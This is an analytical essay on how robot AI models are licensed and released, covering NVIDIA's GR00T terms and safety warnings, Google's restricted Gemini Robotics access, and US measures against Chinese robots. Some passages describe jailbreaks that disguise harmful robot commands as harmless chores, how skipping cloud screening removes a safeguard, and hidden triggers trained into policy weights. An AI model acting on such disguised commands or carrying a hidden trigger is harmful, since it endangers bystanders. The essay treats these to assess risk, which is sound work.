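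N1.7's backbone, an NVIDIA model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, might have learned to refuse harmful requests in writing. But N1.7's action module uses the backbone's internal output, not a written answer, so a request that the backbone would refuse in writing could still produce movement. Such a refusal would count as a guardrail under the license, but it might not prevent anything.

A limit on the model's commands is a better candidate. NVIDIA's definition of a model includes software and configuration files, so a setting that kept joint commands within a certain range would count. Users have to change such settings when they move a model to another robot, and the exception lets them replace a limit meant for one arm with a similar limit suited to the next. If "technical limitation" meant every restriction in the files, such as the number of commands in a chunk, ordinary fine-tuning could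 end the license. NVIDIA can hardly have intended that, because it publishes instructions for adapting N1.7 to new robots.

The protections most likely to prevent an injury, such as a force limit in the low-level controller, an emergency stop or a fence, are usually outside the model. A user could disable all of them without losing the license. GR00T-WholeBodyControl is a partial exception, because NVIDIA has put the weights of its learned controllers under the same license, and a joint limit built into one of them might count as a guardrail. For N1.7, the guardrail condition probably gave bystanders very little protection, so they lose little when NVIDIA leaves it out.

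### The warning that disappeared

The N1 card contains a kind of safety warning that the π0 and SmolVLA releases lack. It concerns functional safety, the engineering discipline of showing that a machine's protective functions, such as stopping an arm when someone reaches into its workspace, work reliably enough to prevent injury. In a copy of the card for a small version of N1, NVIDIA (2025) states that it had neither tested the model for "mission critical applications that require functional safety" nor intended it for them. Anyone who used N1 in such an application did so at their own risk and had to add the necessary guardrails.

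The card also warns that N1 may perform poorly in "highly dynamic environments" and suggests fine-tuning it on scenes with moving obstacles. Moving obstacles in most workplaces include people, but the card doesn't mention injuries.

NVIDIA left the functional-safety warning off the main cards for N1.5 and N1.7, even though N1.5's license was just as restrictive. In the N1.7 card, NVIDIA advises developers to test the model with data from their own application, first in parts and then as a complete system, following the V-model, an engineering method that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. It also makes users responsible for adding guardrails and other safety mechanisms before deployment. The card for the apple model, which runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid, keeps the testing advice but not the sentence about guardrails. Each card refers readers to a separate subcard on safety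 and security, which may still contain the original warning.

The N1.7 text is in some ways more useful to an engineer because it describes what to do, but it omits the earlier warning that NVIDIA has not tested the model for safety-critical work. The tests on the card still measure task completion, such as packing groceries and passing parts between robots, so there is no sign that NVIDIA dropped the warning because it had done the missing tests. The timing is also unfortunate because anyone could put N1.7 into production when it was released, whereas nobody outside NVIDIA could do so with N1.

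### The surgical model

Surgical robots are a hard case for any release policy because an error can directly injure a patient. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H* is a version of N1.6 trained on 601.5 hours of medical robot recordings from seven kinds of robot, including the CMR Versius surgical system. They came from a larger collection by 35 institutions, which includes recordings made in living subjects and in clinics.

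NVIDIA's warning for GR00T-H is much clearer than its warning for N1. The model is for research and development only, and NVIDIA does not intend it for clinical deployment, patient care or medical decisions. A surgeon or hospital manager could understand that without knowing what functional safety is. The license also limited GR00T-H to research and evaluation, so a company could not sell a surgical product based on the model. But a trial on patients might have counted as research under the license, even though the warning excludes patient care.

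A later version, NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7*, is released under the Open Model License instead. That license permits commercial use, so the license terms no longer prevent a company from building a surgical product on the weights. Medical regulators can still prevent this, but NVIDIA itself has to rely mostly on the model card to discourage clinical use.

The Open Model License can give such a card more weight. NVIDIA may label a model "Special-Purpose", meaning it is competent only in a narrow set of tasks and people should not use it for others. The license then makes the user responsible for reviewing those limitations. A surgical model seems an obvious candidate for the label. The Open Model Agreement has no such category, so if NVIDIA moved GR00T-H to it, as it did with the apple model, the license would no longer have even this link to the card.

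### Commercial strategy or a judgment about risk

NVIDIA may have relaxed its terms to sell more hardware, or because it judged that the models were not very dangerous. The public evidence mostly favors the first explanation. In its *EARLY ACCESS* announcement for N1.7, NVIDIA justifies the new license by saying it makes deployment easier, and does not assess physical risk. It also made similar changes to the licenses for its language models, which suggests a general licensing policy more than a conclusion about robots.

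The models were also becoming more capable. N1.7 added control of individual fingers, and in NVIDIA's experiments, increasing the human video used in training from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. 易 reports that NVIDIA used about 403,000 hours of such video for GR00T 2. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more harm if someone misuses it, and companies will use it in more places. A developer that relied on the risk being low would have had good reason to reassess it with each version, and to explain why a model for surgical robots could be released the same way as one for robots that move apples.

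NVIDIA still restricts some models. In November 2026, it released the weights of an image generator for research and evaluation only (Kowalski, 2026, *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron-Labs-Image Weights for Research*). The danger of physical injury does not easily explain why an image generator has tighter terms than a model that can move a humanoid robot.

A reasonable argument supports the second explanation, though NVIDIA has not made it. Factories have safety engineers, fences and legal duties toward their workers, while a student with a robot arm may have none. Allowing commercial use might add mostly careful users to a group that already included careless ones. On this view, the research-only limit kept out the people best equipped to use the model safely, and NVIDIA did not need much confidence in the model itself to remove it. The argument would be stronger if NVIDIA had kept the functional-safety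 warning, because an engineer designing a robot's protective systems needs to know what the developer has not tested.

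## Restricted access: Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models

The public cannot download any of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models. Google offers developers online access to the reasoning models, which plan a task and track its progress. It limits the VLAs, which move the robot, to companies and laboratories it has selected. Restricting access is hardest for Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that runs on the robot, because every user needs a copy of the model.

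### The reason Google gives

Google announced Gemini Robotics On-Device on June 24, 2025, and limited access to trusted testers, who are outside developers it selects to try unreleased models. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, explains that Google wanted to understand the model's "usage and safety profile" and gather feedback.

This is an argument for staged release. A developer that finds a fault in a model with a hundred known users can contact all of them, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. The argument suits robot models well because their failures depend on the robot, the room and the people in it, and no laboratory can test every combination. Physical Intelligence faced the same uncertainty about π0 a few months earlier, but it published the weights and asked everyone for feedback.

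Parada does not describe On-Device as dangerous. Google was "initially" releasing it to testers, which suggests a wider release later. An internal team assesses the real-world impact of all Gemini Robotics models, and Google's Responsibility & Safety Council reviews its assessments. Parada gives no conditions for a wider release, including what either group would need to see, and does not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities.

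The choice of testers also limits what Google can learn. Engineers at a robot maker know to keep people away from a newly trained arm, so Google will see how the model fails for skilled users but learn much less about what happens when a student runs it at home. To find out, Google would have to admit less experienced users in stages, perhaps starting with university laboratories.

### What testers receive

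Testers get the model and a software development kit. With the kit, they can evaluate the model on their own tasks, try it in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and fine-tune it with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. SmolVLA used a similar number, 50 per task. On-Device was the first VLA that Google let outsiders fine-tune.

Google at first trained the model only for ALOHA, the two-armed laboratory system that π0 also supports. It then adapted the model to a pair of Franka arms, which folded a dress and assembled an industrial belt, and to Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik.

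Google tested how well On-Device adapts by fine-tuning it with fewer than 100 examples on seven tasks, including zipping a lunch box, drawing a card and pouring salad dressing. It succeeded about 68% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the flagship Gemini Robotics model, which does not have to fit on a robot's own computer, and about 53% for the "previous best on-device" model.

Google also tested the models on nine tasks with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements. On-Device scored between about 52% and 74% in the three categories, close to the flagship's 60% to 75%, while the older model scored between 11% and 36%. Because On-Device has most of the flagship's ability, a leak of it would expose much of what Google protects by keeping the flagship private.

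Parada does not name the older model. π0 is a plausible candidate, because it could run locally and its weights had been public since February, but OpenVLA and GR00T N1 were also available. How much the restriction achieved depends on which model Google used. If it was π0, the restriction kept an improvement of about 15 percentage points on the adaptation tasks from the public. If it was a weaker model, On-Device's lead over the best open model may have been smaller. Outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out, because they don't have On-Device.

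### Assembling the protection

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it passes through all of them. For On-Device, the safeguards come from different sources, and the tester has to combine them.

If someone tells a kitchen robot to hand a pan of hot oil to a child, Google's recommended setup first sends the instruction to a Gemini model through the Live API, which Google hosts on its own servers. That model can recognize the danger and refuse. If it lets the instruction through, Gemini Robotics On-Device converts the words and camera images into movements. The low-level controller carries out the movements and can cap their speed and force. It might stop the arm from swinging the pan violently, but it has no information about what is in the pan or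 who is receiving it.

On-Device is only the middle part of this arrangement. Its successor, On-Device 2, takes in images, text and actions and outputs only actions, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. It therefore cannot reply that a request is dangerous. A tester who connects the model directly to a microphone and a robot arm, without the Live API, removes the part of the system that Google relies on to judge instructions.

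Some testers may have to do this, because the Live API needs a network connection and Google promotes On-Device for robots with a poor connection or none. The robots that most need a local model are therefore the most likely to lose Google's screening. A developer could install a smaller filter on the robot, or accept only instructions from a fixed list. A fixed list would work for a factory robot that only moves brackets, but it would seriously limit a household robot that is supposed to do whatever its owner asks.

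Gemini Robotics 1.5, one of Google's larger VLAs, outputs text as well as actions, so it can write down its reasoning, according to Google DeepMind's paper *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. The company argues that this makes the model's decisions easier to understand. In one example, a model is given a video of a child near an electrical outlet. It identifies electric shock as the risk and estimates that the last moment to intervene is 3.5 seconds into the video. On-Device 2 leaves no such written record for an engineer to check after an accident.

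Parada recommends that testers evaluate the complete system on Google's safety benchmark and attack every level of the system to find weaknesses. This is sensible advice, and more than Physical Intelligence or Hugging Face gives with its weights. But the tester chooses the robot, the controller and the screening, so Google has not evaluated the system that will run.

Google tells people who want to test its models that it has not tried them on every make of robot and that testers are responsible for using them safely. It also cautions that the models' ability to detect people and stop work is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In July 2026, Parada reported that a newer reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, was better at detecting people and stopping the robot if they came too close, and called this a key requirement in the standards for robots that work beside people. Testers would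 still be wise to install a conventional safety sensor, particularly because ER 2 runs on Google's servers and would stop working if the connection dropped.

### Who has access to which model

In March 2025, Google restricted even its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), to trusted testers. They included Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools, according to a copy of a Verge article, thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google deepmind gemini robotics ai models*. Six months later, Google opened the next version, ER 1.5, to developers in general. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes it as the first broadly available model in the family. Google released ER 1.6 on April 13, 2026, according to TechRound's *Robots that understand the world are coming*, and ER 2 in July.

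The action models are still restricted. Google said it was "initially" giving On-Device to trusted testers, but more than a year later it listed the successor, On-Device 2, as available only to them. The group had grown to more than 100 testers by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Anyone else can join a waitlist through Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* page.

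Google announced its newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10, 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), only Google's robotics partners can use it, and Google has not said whether or when the public will be able to. Google's website also lists an on-device VLA without a version number, so that model may still be On-Device 2.

| Date | Model | Function | Who could use it | Source |
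|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER | Reasoning | Trusted testers | thevergetoday.pages.dev |
| June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Action | Trusted testers | Parada |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Reasoning | Developers, through Google AI Studio and the Gemini API | Google |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Action | Partners, in a private preview | Google DeepMind |
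| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Reasoning | Developers, through Google AI Studio; private preview on Google's enterprise platform | Parada |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 | Action | Early-access partners | Parada |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Action | Early-access partners or trusted testers | Parada; Google DeepMind |
| November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Action | Google's robotics partners | 凤凰网 |

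The reasoning models support Google's account of its policy, because their tester stage did end. But opening them was much less risky than publishing an action model's weights would be. Google hosts the reasoning models on its own servers, where it can refuse requests, correct faults and close accounts. It would permanently give up those controls over an action model by publishing the weights.

People outside the tester program can still use Google's models to move robots. On the day Google restricted On-Device, *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025) showed developers how to use Google's general-purpose Gemini models in robotics, for example to label objects in a robot's camera feed. ER 2 can also give commands to a VLA or to the robot manufacturer's control software. Hansen and Xu point developers to example code for this, and The Next Web reports that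 Google showed ER 2 directing Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

A developer could, in principle, pair ER 2 with another company's VLA, such as π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released without the component that breaks a long chore into steps. ER 2 would plan the steps and π0.5 would carry them out. Developers could therefore use Google's planning ability on robots despite the restriction, which withholds Google's skill at controlling movement. That skill matters most for tasks that open VLAs still do badly.

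### What outsiders can check

Google publishes several of its safety tests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of common-sense knowledge about physical danger, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift. ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe commands within the robot's software, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain.

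The November 2026 addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, is the most relevant to deliberate misuse. It contains hundreds of prompts, covering dozens of kinds of situations, that disguise a harmful request as a normal one. For instance, someone might ask a robot to water the plants when the only thing within reach to water is a power strip. Google has released ASIMOV-Jailbreak as open source.

Along with the benchmark, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 82% for ER 2. It is unclear which test produced these figures. 凤凰网 treats them as ASIMOV-Jailbreak results, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on that benchmark. The 99.5% figure is for Argon, which is a separate model from Gemini Robotics 2.5. At 82% resistance, about 18 of every 100 attacks succeeded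 against ER 2, the reasoning model that Google offers to developers in general.

Outside researchers with access to ER 2 can run ASIMOV-Jailbreak on it and publish the results, but they need Google's permission to test how Gemini Robotics 2.5 or On-Device 2 responds to a harmful instruction that nothing has screened. A malicious user would try to bypass screening, and a careless one might do so by accident. The safety results in Google's July announcement also concern the reasoning model, ER 2, so outsiders know less about the other two models, which Google restricts more tightly.

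The same problem affects Google's performance claims. The company tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real-world tasks. It reported that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and that the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. In a trial with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. The trial took place on working lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

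Google reports a 96% success rate, or one failure in every 25 attempts. 凤凰网 points out that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line moved. For safety, it would be even more useful to know what happened in the failures, because an arm that swings out of its workspace could injure a technician, while a dropped bracket is only a nuisance.

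Open weights make it harder for a developer to control what is published about its model. Shukor and colleagues did not need Physical Intelligence's approval to compare π0 with SmolVLA. A trusted tester could make a similar comparison with Gemini Robotics On-Device, but whether it could publish the results would depend on its agreement with Google. Google could address much of this criticism without opening the weights by giving independent safety researchers access and guaranteeing their right to publish what they find.

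### Commercial reasons for restriction

Restricted access also helps Google's business. The Next Web quotes Parada as saying Google wants to build "the intelligence layer" for every robot. That ambition gives Google good reason to stop competitors from copying its best model and to decide which robot makers receive it first. Partners can also provide data in return. Under a partnership with Boston Dynamics, data from that company's robots will help improve Google's models, according to *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*, a summary of a Wired report. Robot data are scarce, so this may be worth more to Google than a license fee.

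Google also keeps the weights of its main Gemini language models private, but publishes the smaller Gemma models that others, including Physical Intelligence, build on. The Gemini Robotics models therefore follow the company's normal practice. Like NVIDIA's license changes, the policy can be explained without assuming any special judgment about the danger of robots.

The safety reason may still be true, since a company can have both safety and commercial motives, and careful selection of who gets access benefits bystanders whatever the motive. The pattern of access doesn't help distinguish between these motives, because hosting a reasoning model is both safer than publishing its weights and easier to charge for.

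The original On-Device model might be a better test of whether Google restricts access in order to learn about safety. Google has had well over a year to study the model's safety, and its commercial value should have fallen now that On-Device 2 has replaced it. If Google published the old weights, or explained which risk still prevented it, outsiders would have better evidence of a safety motive. If Google did neither, a commercial motive would seem more likely, although Google might also fear that the old weights would reveal something about its newer models.

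### When the model runs offline

Google receives every request sent to ER 2 and can cut off a user who keeps asking for something dangerous. On-Device can run on a disconnected robot, so Google depends on testers to tell it about misuse or accidents. This weakens the case for the tester program, because one of Google's reasons for it is to study how people use the model.

Google retains some control that Physical Intelligence gave up by letting people download π0 anonymously. It can reject applicants who have no experience or no plausible purpose. It can make testers sign terms that require them to report accidents and forbid them to share the model, and it knows whom to hold responsible if they don't comply. It can also refuse to supply the next version.

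Restricted access also means fewer users. Google had more than 100 testers in July 2026, whereas users have published hundreds of fine-tuned versions of π0.5, and others have presumably used it without publishing anything. If the same small share of each group is careless, Google's group would contain far fewer careless users, even if Google didn't select testers for competence.

If one tester, or someone who broke into a tester's computers, put a usable copy of On-Device online, the model would no longer be secret, and other people could copy it as freely as π0. Every additional tester adds to that risk, so Google has to weigh the feedback from a larger group against the chance of losing control of the model. A leak would probably be easier to investigate than ordinary misuse, since only a limited number of organizations have the files, but an investigation would not remove the copies already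 in circulation.

A leak would also do more damage now than in 2025. Google trained the first On-Device model for one kind of robot, and a person with a different robot would have had to adapt it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements learned on one robot to another without specialized training for each. On-Device 2 uses the same techniques, which make it much more convenient for honest users but also remove some of the practical obstacles for someone who obtained the weights without permission.

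## Open Chinese robot models and the national security objection

Chinese companies and universities publish the weights of robot policies, and the US government has linked some of these companies to China's military. Since July 2026 the United States has kept most new foreign-made mobile robots off its market, but its rules on robots do not stop an American from downloading Chinese weights and running them on an American machine.

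### What Chinese developers have published

Researchers at Tsinghua University released RDT-1B, a policy for two-armed robots, under the permissive MIT license in October 2024, about four months before Physical Intelligence published π0's weights. Other open Chinese models include AgiBot's GO-1, X Square Robot's WALL-OSS, Ant Group's LingBot-VLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the predecessor of the model Xiaomi announced in August 2026.

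Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes humanoids and robot dogs, has published several models under the name UnifoLM. *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025) describes an open-source world model, which predicts how a scene will change as a robot acts. Developers can use it as a simulator to produce training data, or connect it to an action module so that the robot takes the predicted result into account. *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026) reports that a single VLA policy completed 12 categories of manipulation task on real robots. According to a caption that Acento reposted, Unitree has also announced UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, which coordinates tabletop work with whole-body movement, and called it fully open source.

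Unitree requires users to log in and agree to share their contact information before downloading its world model, *UnifoLM-WMA-0*, according to a copy of the download page. Unitree therefore has a list of the people who downloaded the files, or at least of the names they gave, but this gives it no control over what those people do with their copies.

Commercial users of UnifoLM-VLA-0 may also have to consider NVIDIA's license. Humanoid.Guide's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* describes the model as built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T. NVIDIA limits the older GR00T weights to research use. That limit does not matter if Unitree borrowed only code, but if Unitree started from those weights, a company that puts its model into a product could be breaking NVIDIA's terms even without downloading anything from NVIDIA.

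### Why Chinese developers publish

Product Hunt's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* interprets Unitree's release as an invitation to researchers and companies to help develop general-purpose robots sooner. Physical Intelligence gave much the same reason for publishing π0. Unitree, like NVIDIA, sells hardware. It recorded the real-robot data for UnifoLM-VLA-0 on its own G1 humanoid, so the easiest way to use the model is to buy a G1.

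Government policy encourages openness too. In its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy, China's State Council called for support for open-source AI communities and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions toward student credits and in staff assessments.

Neither the commercial motive nor the policy requires a company to publish everything. Humanoid.Guide also lists UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3, a newer Unitree model that uses spoken requests and visual input from the room to carry out chores such as loading a dishwasher. Unitree had published neither weights nor code for it. Physical Intelligence appears to have made the same choice with π0.7, so an open release from either company is weak evidence that its next model will be open.

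### The case against Chinese robots

On May 6, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) set out its case against Unitree in a letter to the secretaries of defense and commerce and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, signed it with 22 other members of Congress.

They began with Unitree's customers and partners. Unitree had sold robots to two Chinese universities known for weapons research, and in 2025 it partnered with a company that helped develop the Chinese army's "Machine Wolf" robot. In 2024 a Unitree robot carrying a rifle appeared in a joint exercise of the Chinese and Cambodian armed forces.

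The members also cited the use of Unitree robots by police forces, prisons and defense installations in the United States. One vendor planned to place 100 in a state prison system and eventually 1,000. Security researchers had found a remote-access service on Unitree robots that the company had not told users about. Together, these facts suggest that a supplier to China's military might be able to watch through robots inside American prisons and perhaps control them.

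Moolenaar has since added an economic argument. In remarks quoted in Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026), he accused Chinese robot makers of using state subsidies to flood the market with artificially cheap products and spending the revenue on weaponized robots. He warned that American competitors could go bankrupt, leaving the United States dependent on China. Lawmakers compare this with how China came to dominate the drone market, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).

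Market figures give the warning some support. China has roughly 85% of the world humanoid market, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to figures in SecurityWeek.

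The committee's letter is about robots, not open weights, but its argument applies fairly well to them too. A free model that works best on Unitree's robots helps Unitree sell them. Laboratories that build on the model will write software and record data for those robots, which makes switching to another supplier harder. The argument applies most strongly to a model like UnifoLM-VLA-0 and much less to RDT-1B, whose developers have no robot to sell.

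Critics suspect that protectionism is part of the motive. Ghosh (2026) suggests in *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill* that one of the bills is probably also meant to protect American industries that have fallen behind. China's foreign ministry accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

### What the United States has restricted

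The committee asked for an investigation of Unitree and suggested three lists the government might add it to. The government has since acted on two of them.

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its 1260H list of companies that it says support China's military. It also added Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and the list now has 188 companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. A ban on direct defense contracts with listed companies took effect on June 30. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reported that Alibaba denied having military ties and threatened legal action. Nine Republican lawmakers had asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to list Xiaomi as well, according to Han in the South China Morning Post.

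Companies can challenge a Pentagon listing in court. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider whether the drone maker DJI belongs on the list (Chu, 2026, *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI’s Pentagon listing*).

The FCC went further than the committee had asked. On July 28, 2026, it added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, whatever the maker's nationality (FCC, 2026). Equipment on that list cannot get the authorization that most electronic devices need to be imported or sold in the United States. The category consists of robots that move over the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. It includes humanoids, robot dogs and robot vacuum cleaners, but excludes stationary industrial arms.

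A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component cost. Models that the FCC had already authorized can stay on sale, and the measure does not affect federal government purchases, according to the FCC fact sheet.

The definition of a covered robot mentions model weights as part of its software. But according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), whether the rule applies depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. The rule covers a new Unitree humanoid that runs π0, but not an American-made humanoid that runs Unitree's weights. The software's origin matters only if a manufacturer applies for an exemption from the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, because the application includes a question about the onboard software's country of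 origin.

Congress is considering further limits. The House version of the annual defense bill would ban the Pentagon from buying humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). This provision and a separate bill by Moolenaar, H.R. 9129, are both called the GUARD Act. Robbins (2026) testified in favor of Moolenaar's bill for AUVSI, an industry association, but asked Congress to pair restrictions with a national robotics strategy and investment in American suppliers. The defense bill was still unfinished on November 17, when Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to act in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. A Senate bill sponsored by Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer would stop the entire federal government from buying or operating most Chinese humanoids. Fox News' *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen* described it as pending.

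| Measure | What it restricts | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 1260H list | Defense contracts with listed companies, including Unitree and Alibaba | Contract ban in force since June 30, 2026 | Stan; Tech Times |
| FCC Covered List | New models of foreign-produced mobile robots | In force since July 28, 2026 | FCC |
| Section 163 of the House defense bill | Pentagon purchases of humanoids from foreign adversaries | Passed by the House July 22, 2026; bill unfinished in mid-November | Cleary Trade Watch; Tiahrt |
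| H.R. 9129 | Humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary countries, through the Covered List | Introduced June 3, 2026; House testimony in July | Ripon Advance; Robbins |
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase and use of most Chinese humanoids | Pending in mid-2026 | Fox News |

None of these measures bars an American company or university from downloading a Chinese robot policy. The 1260H list could still cause problems for defense suppliers, because its restrictions also cover buying listed companies' products through third parties. It is unclear whether free Alibaba weights used in an American robot would count as such a product.

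### Insecure robots, hidden behavior and dependence

Arguments about Chinese robots often combine three different risks. A robot's software may give outsiders access or send data abroad. A model's developer may have trained hidden behavior into its weights. A country may come to depend on a rival for its robots. These risks differ greatly in the evidence for them and in their relevance to open weights.

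**Insecure robots.** In March 2025, researchers reported that the remote-access service on Unitree robots was on by default and connected them to the company's servers in China, and they identified 1,900 connected robots. Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* describes a Unitree humanoid that an attacker could take over and that continuously sent operating data to a remote server without its user's explicit knowledge. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the government's case for the FCC listing also included a weakness that exposed camera feeds, audio and floor plans from thousands of household robots in early 2026.

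Accounts of Unitree's response conflict. Improve the News, which presents opposing views side by side, includes one account that the company left its robots exposed after researchers warned it and another that it quickly addressed the problems.

These findings show that outsiders could spy through the robots or control them. The committee infers a connection to the Chinese government because Unitree stores user data in China, where the law requires companies to comply with state security demands. That is a good reason to keep the robots out of a prison or a military base, but the letter does not cite a case in which the Chinese government used this access.

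Downloaded weights mostly avoid this risk. If a laboratory runs UnifoLM-VLA-0 on its own computer and an American robot, with the network disconnected, no camera images go to China. The laboratory still has to check the accompanying code and the file format, since some older checkpoint formats can contain executable code. Replacing Unitree's model with π0 does not secure a Unitree robot, because the remote-access service is part of the robot's own software.

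**Hidden behavior.** A developer could train a policy to act normally until a particular object or phrase appears, and then do something else. A warehouse robot might handle boxes correctly for months and drop them only when it sees a certain symbol. Researchers have trained such triggers into language models, so the concern is reasonable. But there appears to be no public case of a trigger in a Chinese robot model. The incidents K&L Gates describes from the government's case all involve access to robots through their software or network connections.

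Publishing the weights only partly reduces this risk. Anyone can test an open model in simulation as often as they like, but random testing is unlikely to include a rare trigger. Nobody can read a network's weights the way a programmer reads source code. A cautious user could fine-tune the model on trusted recordings, but this might not remove the behavior. The user could also set a force limit in the low-level controller, which would reduce the harm the behavior could do.

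FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, told the Commerce Department in a comment on industrial robot imports that dependence on China is a separate risk from security flaws. Even a perfectly secure Chinese robot would leave its American owner dependent on China for spare parts and replacements. Market figures clearly show dependence on Chinese hardware. It extends to parts such as motors and magnets, so American robot makers may also depend on China.

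Dependence on weights is milder than dependence on hardware. If Unitree stopped publishing weights, every existing copy of UnifoLM-VLA-0 would still run. Users would lose future versions and might have to repeat some work to move to another model. A factory that could no longer get replacement joints for its humanoids would have a more serious problem.

### American and Chinese components in the same robot

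The American and Chinese robot industries are difficult to separate. The backbone of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and NVIDIA's reference humanoid, a standard machine for researchers to develop on, is a Unitree robot. NVIDIA's open robot work therefore relies on two companies that the Pentagon lists as supporting China's military.

The Qwen component raises the question of hidden behavior again. Copying learned weights could transfer a hidden trigger, but copying only an architecture, which is the arrangement of a network's layers, could not. A trigger in Alibaba's weights would have to survive NVIDIA's further training and then affect the separate module that produces the movements. Alibaba would also have had to plan for their use in robots that other companies would build later. Deliberate sabotage by this route therefore seems unlikely, though testing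 could not completely exclude it.

Technology has also moved from the United States to China. Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that US military funding had supported, according to *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). A copy of Unitree's code page shows that the instructions for UnifoLM-VLA-0 include installing Hugging Face's LeRobot. The committee's letter cites waivers that the US Army issued for Unitree robot dogs in 2023 and 2024.

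Some products mix American and Chinese technology so thoroughly that a label such as "Chinese robot" is not very informative. Walberg (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the Commerce Department to look at Omnipresent Robotics, an American company that planned to import components and control software from AgiBot, assemble humanoids and sell them under its own name. Its parent company planned to use an initial 143 of the robots at a data center and robotics laboratory in Michigan. Omnipresent also saw a market for AI models trained on data from the robots. Such a model would have an American developer and American training data, but it would have learned to control a robot built from Chinese components.

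K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign-produced robots that may enter the United States under its research and development allowance from 4,000 to 40. If the FCC adopts the proposal, American laboratories could find it harder to test any control policy, including an American one, on the newest Chinese humanoids.

### Would restricting American weights keep the capability scarce?

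Export-control officials use the term "foreign availability" when buyers can get a comparable product from another country, in which case a ban at home achieves little. The Chinese releases are strong evidence that this is already true of robot policies like π0. Even if every American developer withdrew its weights, people could still download RDT-1B, Unitree's models and the many existing copies of π0.

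It is harder to establish how good the Chinese models are. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, Unitree reports an average of 98.7% for UnifoLM-VLA-0, compared with 97.0% for GR00T N1.6 and 96.9% for π0.5. But Unitree took the scores in its comparison from papers and project pages. It lists the original π0 at 94.2%, whereas the SmolVLA paper lists it at 86.0%. That difference of about eight points for the same model is much larger than Unitree's lead of about two points over its best-known American competitors. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to distinguish between the top models.

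A Chinese open model appears to have matched the American open models of its generation on simulated tasks. This does not show that it matched them on real robots, or that any open Chinese model equals Gemini Robotics 2.5. Google may therefore still be withholding abilities that no downloadable model has.

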